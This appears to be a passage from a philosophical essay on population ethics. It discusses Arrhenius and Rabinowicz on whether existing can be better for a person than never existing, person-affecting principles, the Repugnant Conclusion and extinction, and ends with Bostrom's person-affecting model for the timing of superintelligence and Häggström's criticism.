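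We can use the angel simply as a test, by imagining ourselves in its position and asking what we would prefer. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also do something more ambitious. They apply the fitting-attitudes analysis, on which to be valuable is to be something we ought to favour. On this analysis, A is better for a person p than B exactly when we ought to prefer A to B for p's sake. In the abstract of the 2012 version, they rest their whole case on the analysis, saying that claims about the value of existence make sense if one adheres to it.

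The analysis is circular if "for p's sake" means "caring only about what is better for p", and it may be false if the phrase means something else. For example, if feeling sorrow at other people's suffering makes a person morally better, we might want her to feel it for her own sake, although it is not obvious that the sorrow is good for her. In 2015, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggested that a circular analysis may be preferable, since it can still show people who have both concepts how they are connected.

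That is a reasonable defence of circular analyses in general, but it weakens this one as an argument. Someone who gives the negative answer will say that the angel has nothing to prefer when the person does not exist in one of the outcomes. If "for her sake" already means "in view of what is better for her", this opponent has no new reason to accept that the angel can have such a preference. The 2010 description of the angel's choices ended with the words "Or so it may seem, at least", which the 2015 chapter leaves out.

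Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, proposes that a life has positive welfare if and only if it is better for the person to exist with that life than not to exist. This definition makes it trivial that the angel prefers a life with positive welfare to non-existence. The dispute is then over whether any lives have positive welfare in this sense, and Broome would deny that any do. Arrhenius describes the debate over the existential question as "not yet resolved".

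### Can an abstract state be better for anyone?

The 2015 chapter has a section, absent in 2010, on an objection that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz credit to Erik Carlson. Their reply to Broome relies on abstract states, which exist whether or not they obtain. The objection is that a state can make things better for Maria only by obtaining, not merely by existing. Her existing and her never existing cannot both obtain, so if "better for" relates the obtaining of one state to the obtaining of another, it can never hold between these two.

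They reply that this would rule out far too much. A country cannot be at peace and at war at the same time either, yet we say that peace is better. They therefore take abstract states to be better or worse, and add that a state which does not obtain contributes no value to the actual world. The fitting-attitudes analysis supports their view, since we can want a state to obtain, or contemplate it with pleasure, when it does not.

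In a note, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider another solution that would restore the negative answer. We could say that peace is better than war because the goodness peace would have is greater than the goodness war would have. Degrees of goodness are abstract, so both degrees can exist together even though peace and war cannot. But if Maria had never existed, her non-existence would have had no degree of goodness for her, so there would be nothing to compare with the goodness of her life. They reply that this solution gets the order of explanation wrong. Philosophers influenced by measurement theory commonly hold that we must judge what is better than what before we can assign degrees of goodness, just as we compare rods before we assign them lengths.

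Bykvist's later criticism, in *Being and Well-Being* (2015), is harder to answer. He now asks whether a state could make things better for you, rather than whether a state that is better for you would still be better for you if it obtained. On his account, valuable states are possible value-makers, so a state that never obtains can be good for you as long as it could have made things good for you. Peace and war both pass this test, but Maria's never existing fails it, because if that state obtained there would be no one for whom it could make things better or worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's reply that the objection rules out too much therefore fails against this version. They can still claim that we can prefer one state to another for Maria's sake, but Bykvist can deny that such a preference is fitting.

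Christian Piller, in *Glad to be alive* (2023), accepts that non-existence "fails to make any contact" with the categories of personal value. But he argues that whatever satisfies a standard satisfies it better than something that fails to, even if the failure is conceptual. Maria's life meets the standard for being good for her, and her non-existence cannot, so her life is better for her. The principle also implies, oddly, that a fine violin is better by the standards for violins than the number seven. This is not clearly false, though it sounds silly, and someone who accepts it can say that existence is better for Maria without giving non-existence a value of its own.

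### Must the person exist?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz assume throughout that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. They defend the assumption only briefly, in a note. A child can be afraid of a monster that doesn't exist, and if fear is a relation between the child and the monster, the assumption is false. They find this account of fear and similar attitudes attractive at first but think that allowing relations to things that don't exist leads to too many other problems.

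On some views about possibility, Maria would exist even if she had never been born. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If so, Maria would still exist in one of them even if she were absent from this one, and Broome's argument would not apply. Timothy Williamson holds that everything exists necessarily, so Maria would have existed as a merely possible person, neither concrete nor abstract. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that anything could be better or worse for such a being. They also reject the suggestion that people are abstract objects, because abstract objects have no bodies, feel nothing and make no decisions.

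Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve go further, claiming that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists. They keep Converse and Accessibility but weaken Actualism, so that it applies only to people who exist in none of the outcomes under consideration. They argue that we can discuss what would have happened if Pope Francis had married, and that it is only a small step to discuss the further children Nelson and Emma Hamilton would have had if he had survived Trafalgar. On this view, if a son of Nelson and Hamilton would have had a great life, it is worse for him that he was never born. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that this son has no welfare level, but to make the comparison they need only some level of welfare in life that counts as equivalent to never existing.

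The step is larger than they suggest. The claim about the Pope concerns an actual man, but the claim about Nelson's son concerns no actual person, and it takes a very full description to pick out one possible son rather than many. Still, they have found a problem for Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. Suppose we can decide whether to create a person whose life would be awful. The guardian angel prefers that he never exist, so by the fitting-attitudes analysis, never existing is better for him. But if we irrevocably decide not to create him, he will never exist, and never existing is no longer better for him. It is strange that our decision should make this difference.

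In 2010, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz wrote that the angel "would choose" between outcomes. They say this wording invited a misinterpretation, and in 2015 they wrote that the angel "would prefer" one of them. The new wording does not remove the problem, because they still say that one ought to prefer non-existence for the sake of a person who may never exist. They could restrict the analysis to people who do exist. They could then say only that the person we decide not to create would have had a life worse for him than never existing, if he had lived it, but that seems reason enough not to create him.

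Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also describe a problem with the view that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If Fiona and Georgina both exist and only one can receive a treatment, worth 70 to Fiona or 69 to Georgina, fairness seems to require giving them equal chances. Now suppose that neither exists, that exactly one of them will, and that life would be worth 70 to Fiona or 69 to Georgina. If existing is a benefit like any other, fairness again requires equal chances, but it seems absurd that we would wrong Georgina by ensuring that Fiona exists instead. They conclude that benefits from being created may carry less moral weight than benefits to existing people, but admit that they cannot explain why.

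Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert, in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), argue that Broome's premises rule out even ordinary comparisons between two lives for the same person. The first premise is that nothing is better for a person unless she exists. The second is that if A is ever better for her than B, it would be better for her whichever of the two obtained. Greaves and Cusbert see no reason to accept the second premise without also accepting that such a comparison, if true at all, is true whichever possible world is actual. But anyone who might not have existed is missing from some possible world. By the first premise, nothing is better for her in that world, so if the comparisons never vary, nothing is better for her in any world. Even a life without toothache would not be better for her than the same life with it.

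One of the premises must therefore be rejected. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz let the comparisons depend on what is actual, while Greaves and Cusbert deny that the person must exist for the comparison to hold. Greaves and Cusbert point out that some descriptions can be true of people who do not exist. For example, if Tom had never existed, Ameena's house would have been free of Tom. They then analyse "A is better for Maria than B" as a comparison between two possible lives, the way things would go for her in A and in B. Lives in this sense are properties, which exist whether or not anyone has them, and never being born counts as a "null life". Bykvist and Rabinowicz have both asked how this analysis handles the statement that Peggy chose to stay in although it would have been better for her to go out, since a person chooses, not a life. Greaves and Cusbert hope to answer this but do not in the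 paper.

If their analysis is correct, Broome's argument fails, and so does the reason for denying that it would have been worse for Maria if she had never existed. The existential question becomes whether a null life is worse than a good one or cannot be ranked against it. Greaves and Cusbert regard this as a question for ethics rather than metaphysics and leave it open.

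## What follows for person-affecting views and arguments about extinction

The existential question matters to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mainly because of the Person Affecting Restriction, which says that if outcome A is better (or worse) than outcome B, then A is better (or worse) than B for at least one individual in A or in B. They apply it only where welfare alone is at stake, since someone who also values beauty or desert would otherwise have reason to reject it. The restriction is fairly uncontroversial when the same people exist in both outcomes, though it rules out some extreme forms of egalitarianism. If different people exist in the two outcomes, its implications depend on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

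### Future Bliss or Hell

Suppose that everyone alive now will fare equally well whether we choose A or B. If we choose A, the people who come after us will have excellent lives. If we choose B, the same number of people will come after us, but they will be different people with hellish lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this the Future Bliss or Hell Case, and they take A to be clearly better.

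Someone who combines the restriction with the negative answer to the existential question cannot agree that A is better. On the negative answer, existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, so A is not better for the people in bliss and B is not worse for the people in hell. The two outcomes are equally good for the rest of us. A is therefore better for no one, and by the restriction it is not better than B. The two outcomes must be equally good or incomparable, however many people would suffer in B and however badly.

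A defender of the negative answer could follow Parfit and Bykvist and say that life in hell is bad for the people who live it, even if it is not worse for them than never existing. That seems true, but it does not satisfy the restriction, which requires A to be better for someone. Parfit and Broome avoid the problem by not endorsing the restriction. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously hold both the restriction and the negative answer, although they treat Narveson and David Heyd as accepting the restriction and quote both in support of the negative answer.

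### Sufferers who never exist

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend the affirmative answer by letting "better for" depend on who actually exists. That answer removes the difficulty, since A is then better for the people in bliss, but their defence creates a new problem. Suppose now that A contains only the people alive today, while B contains them and a later population in hell. If we choose A, the sufferers never exist, so nothing is better for them than anything else. Everyone else fares equally well in both outcomes, so A is better for nobody, and the restriction implies that it is not better than B. Yet if we had chosen B, the sufferers would have existed and A would have been better for them.

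It is hard to accept that A is better than B only if we fail to choose it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace the mistake to a difference between the two relations. "Better for" cannot hold without the person, as their reply to Broome assumes, but "better" relates only the two outcomes, so whether it holds need not depend on our choice. They therefore adopt a weaker principle, which they adapt from Holtug:

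- The Wide Person Affecting Restriction: if A is better than B, then A would be better than B for someone who would exist if either A or B came about.

In the revised case, A would be better for the sufferers if B came about, so A can be better than B even if they never exist. The wide version also eases the problem that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raised about preventing an awful life. Once we have decided not to create a person, never existing is no longer better for him, but the outcome without him can still be better.

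Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that even the wide version may be too strong. Imagine a woman who devotes her life to saving a forest and wants it to survive whether or not she is there. She exists in the actual outcome but not in outcomes A or B, and the forest survives only in A. If achieving her goal makes an outcome better for her, A may be better for her than B, and perhaps better overall, even though it would be better for nobody who exists in A or B. They leave this open, because if she had wanted the forest cleared, B would have been better for her instead.

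### What the wide version rules out

If existence can be better for a person than non-existence, the wide version of the restriction implies that adding people with lives worth living, while affecting no one else, cannot make an outcome worse, because nobody would be better off without the addition. The restriction may still seem weak, because it allows any ranking of two outcomes when each contains happy people who are missing from the other. Each outcome is then better for someone.

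This is enough to rule out two well-known theories. Suppose 1,000 people at welfare 25 are added to a population of 1,000 people at welfare 100. Under average utilitarianism, the larger population is worse because average welfare falls from 100 to 62.5. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before summing. If that critical level is 30, each added person contributes minus 5, and the value of the population falls from 70,000 to 65,000. Both theories therefore imply that the larger population is worse, although it would be worse for no one.

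However, the wide version does not imply that the larger population is better. Arrhenius gives the example of a theory that uses a range of critical levels and ranks one population above another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 30, adding people at welfare 25 makes the population better at some levels and worse at others, so the two populations are incomparable. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Getting Personal*, discusses the related intuition that adding people within some range of welfare makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, a life in that range can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better.

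### Back to the Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz then consider a principle that does require some additions to be improvements:

- Subjunctive Weak Pareto: A is better than B if, whichever of the two came about, A would be better than B for everyone who then existed.

Where only welfare matters, this seems very hard to deny. But together with the affirmative answer, it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In one population, 1,000 people have welfare 100. In a second, the same people have welfare 101 and 99,000 others have welfare 1. The original people are better off in the second population, and on the affirmative answer the added people are better off than if they had never existed. By Subjunctive Weak Pareto, the second population is better.

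In the next step, all 100,000 people move to welfare 2. The original people lose 99 each and the others gain 1 each, so total welfare is unchanged. Someone who gives extra weight to the best off may think this makes things worse. But the inequality aversion condition that Arrhenius uses requires only that *some* number of added people makes the equal population at least as good. Even if each unit lost by the best off counts a hundred times as much as a unit gained by the worst off, 9.9 million added people are enough. By transitivity, a large enough population at welfare 2 is better than 1,000 people at welfare 100.

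This differs from the Mere Addition Paradox, where the larger population was only "not worse" than the original one, so a person could stop the chain by calling the two incomparable. Here the original people gain a little, so Subjunctive Weak Pareto implies that the larger population is better, and the two can't be incomparable.

Rabinowicz suggested another response to Arrhenius: applying a critical level to "better for" as well. A life at welfare 1 would then be worth living but neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. Arrhenius objects that his definition of positive welfare rules out such a life. The suggestion also brings back a mild form of Future Bliss or Hell. Suppose the critical level is 10, and compare a population in which everyone has welfare 5 with an equally large population of different people at welfare 3. Neither outcome would be better for anyone, so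 by the wide restriction the happier population is not better.

Someone who believes in superior goods might instead reject inequality aversion, arguing that moving everyone to welfare 2 destroys something that no number of small gains can replace. Arrhenius replies that lives at welfare 2 could contain plenty of superior goods, along with enough pain to cancel most of their value. He also points out that anyone can reject inequality aversion, whether or not they accept the restriction. If that is how we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, making ethics more person-affecting hasn't helped us avoid it.

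In their joint chapter, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say we can treat the derivation either as a new argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion or as a reason to be cautious about principles as tempting as Subjunctive Weak Pareto. Arrhenius, writing alone, says he has no suggestion for how to undermine the principle once we accept the affirmative answer.

He also proves that giving it up would not be enough. Suppose that 1,000 people at welfare 100 are at least as good as any population at very low positive welfare, however large. They are then at least as good as a huge population at welfare 3, which is better than the same population at welfare 2. By inequality aversion, if the population is large enough, having everyone at 2 is at least as good as having the original 1,000 people at 101 and the rest at 1. So having only the 1,000 people at 100 must be better than having them at 101 and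 the rest at 1. But it would be better for nobody, since the 1,000 people would have less welfare and the others would not exist. The wide restriction therefore rules out this ranking. The proof works with either answer to the existential question. It is more damaging than the first proof because it uses the restriction itself.

### Extinction

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do not discuss human extinction in "The Value of Existence", so applying their principles to it goes beyond their argument. Suppose that humanity either dies out peacefully because everyone alive today has no children, or continues for many generations of happy people. Existing people fare equally well either way. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) sets out a comparison of this form, where some people exist in both outcomes and others in only one, while questioning Jeff McMahan's intuition that extinction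 would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes.

On the negative answer, survival is not better for the future people or for us, so the restriction implies that it is not better than extinction. The affirmative answer removes this obstacle, because survival would be better for everyone in the later generations. But this does not show that survival is better, since the wide restriction gives only a necessary condition for one outcome to be better than another. Subjunctive Weak Pareto does not imply that survival is better either, because it applies only when everyone gains, including people alive today.

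The results change if existing people would gain or lose from humanity's survival. In the table, every future person has a good life and every existing person is affected in the same way.

| Effect of survival on existing people | Negative answer and the restriction | Affirmative answer and the wide restriction | The same, with Subjunctive Weak Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| They gain | Survival can be better | Survival can be better | Survival is better |
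| No effect | Neither can be better | Survival can be better | Survival can be better |
| They lose | Only extinction can be better | Either can be better | Either can be better |

We could conclude that survival is better in the middle row if we adopted a stronger principle, that an outcome is better whenever it would be better for someone and worse for no one. But that principle implies that adding any life worth living would improve the world, which nobody who believes in a neutral range can accept.

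Arrhenius rejects the intuition that adding people is neutral. In a talk on climate policy, *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics* (2018), he mentions that after extinction there would never be people again and says that we must take this risk into account. He argues that if adding people is neutral, then adding a group with very high welfare and adding an equally large group with very low welfare leave the world equally good. But adding the happier group is surely better. This refutes neutrality if all outcomes are comparable. If they are not, both additions might be incomparable with adding nobody, even though one is better than the other. Arrhenius holds that this still does not save the intuition, but he refers to other work for the argument.

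Most ways humanity might die out are far from peaceful. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths the process involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad because everything that would have come later is lost. Torres counts Narveson's person-affecting utilitarianism as an equivalence view and holds one too, but insists that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. Accepting the person-affecting restriction and denying that existence can be better or worse for a person than non-existence leads to an equivalence view as far as welfare is concerned. Someone who thinks existence can be better or worse for a person can hold either kind of view.

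When a catastrophe would kill existing people and preventing it would require little sacrifice from them, this disagreement has little practical importance. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) make the similar point that every theory of population ethics may favour the same climate policy. The disagreement matters much more if existing people stand to gain from running a risk of extinction.

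### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He evaluates the choice only by the interests of people already alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves an impersonal analysis for future work.

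In his simplest model, we either launch immediately or never launch. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

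(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, launching raises life expectancy from 40 years to 140. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them only 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be about 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's other models, we can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is only about eight months. Bostrom also shows that the best wait can be longer if people care less about distant years, or if they value additional years less the longer they live. Giving priority to the worse off generally shortens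 it, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system that can do general human-level work is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

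Although Bostrom calls his standard person-affecting, it is narrower than the restriction and does not follow from it. The restriction requires a better outcome to be better for someone, but it does not determine how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or limit "someone" to people alive today. A child who will be born next month whatever we decide about AI will exist in both outcomes, so even on the negative answer, one can be better for her than the other. On the affirmative answer, we can also count the interests of people who would exist in only one outcome. Suppose a launch would give everyone alive today 1,400 good years but give later generations hellish lives. Launching would be better by Bostrom's standard, but under the wide restriction we can say that never launching would be better.

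The choice between a very risky launch and no launch resembles the bottom row of the table. If humanity would otherwise survive, refusing to launch protects future generations, but existing people give up many expected years of life. The principles that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss compare outcomes rather than gambles, so applying them here requires further assumptions. Even with those assumptions, Subjunctive Weak Pareto would not settle the choice, because the interests of existing and future people conflict. Bostrom's standard gives an answer only because it leaves out future people.

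### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today", which he finds especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom can argue for speed and then, if challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

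Another of Häggström's objections applies even if only existing people count. Many of them, including Häggström himself, care about what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others who are alive today, and suggests that the wishes of the old for their grandchildren and of the young for their grandparents may roughly cancel out. He acknowledges in a note that people may also have preferences about possible future generations, but he leaves these out of his models. If satisfying them is part of what makes a person's life go well, existing people lose more from extinction than their remaining years, and the break-even risk is lower than 97 per cent. If welfare consists only of experiences, the objection has less force, because nobody would be alive to experience the disappointment.

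Bostrom told other readers who raised similar objections online that he would not defend the existing-people standard as correct or as his considered view. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. He also agreed that a patient should have the final say about surgery, but argued that analysing the risks can still help them decide.

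This is a good reason to study the standard, but it makes the 97 per cent figure much less useful as a guide to action. The best date depends on how much weight the other components receive, and they may favour a very different one. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.
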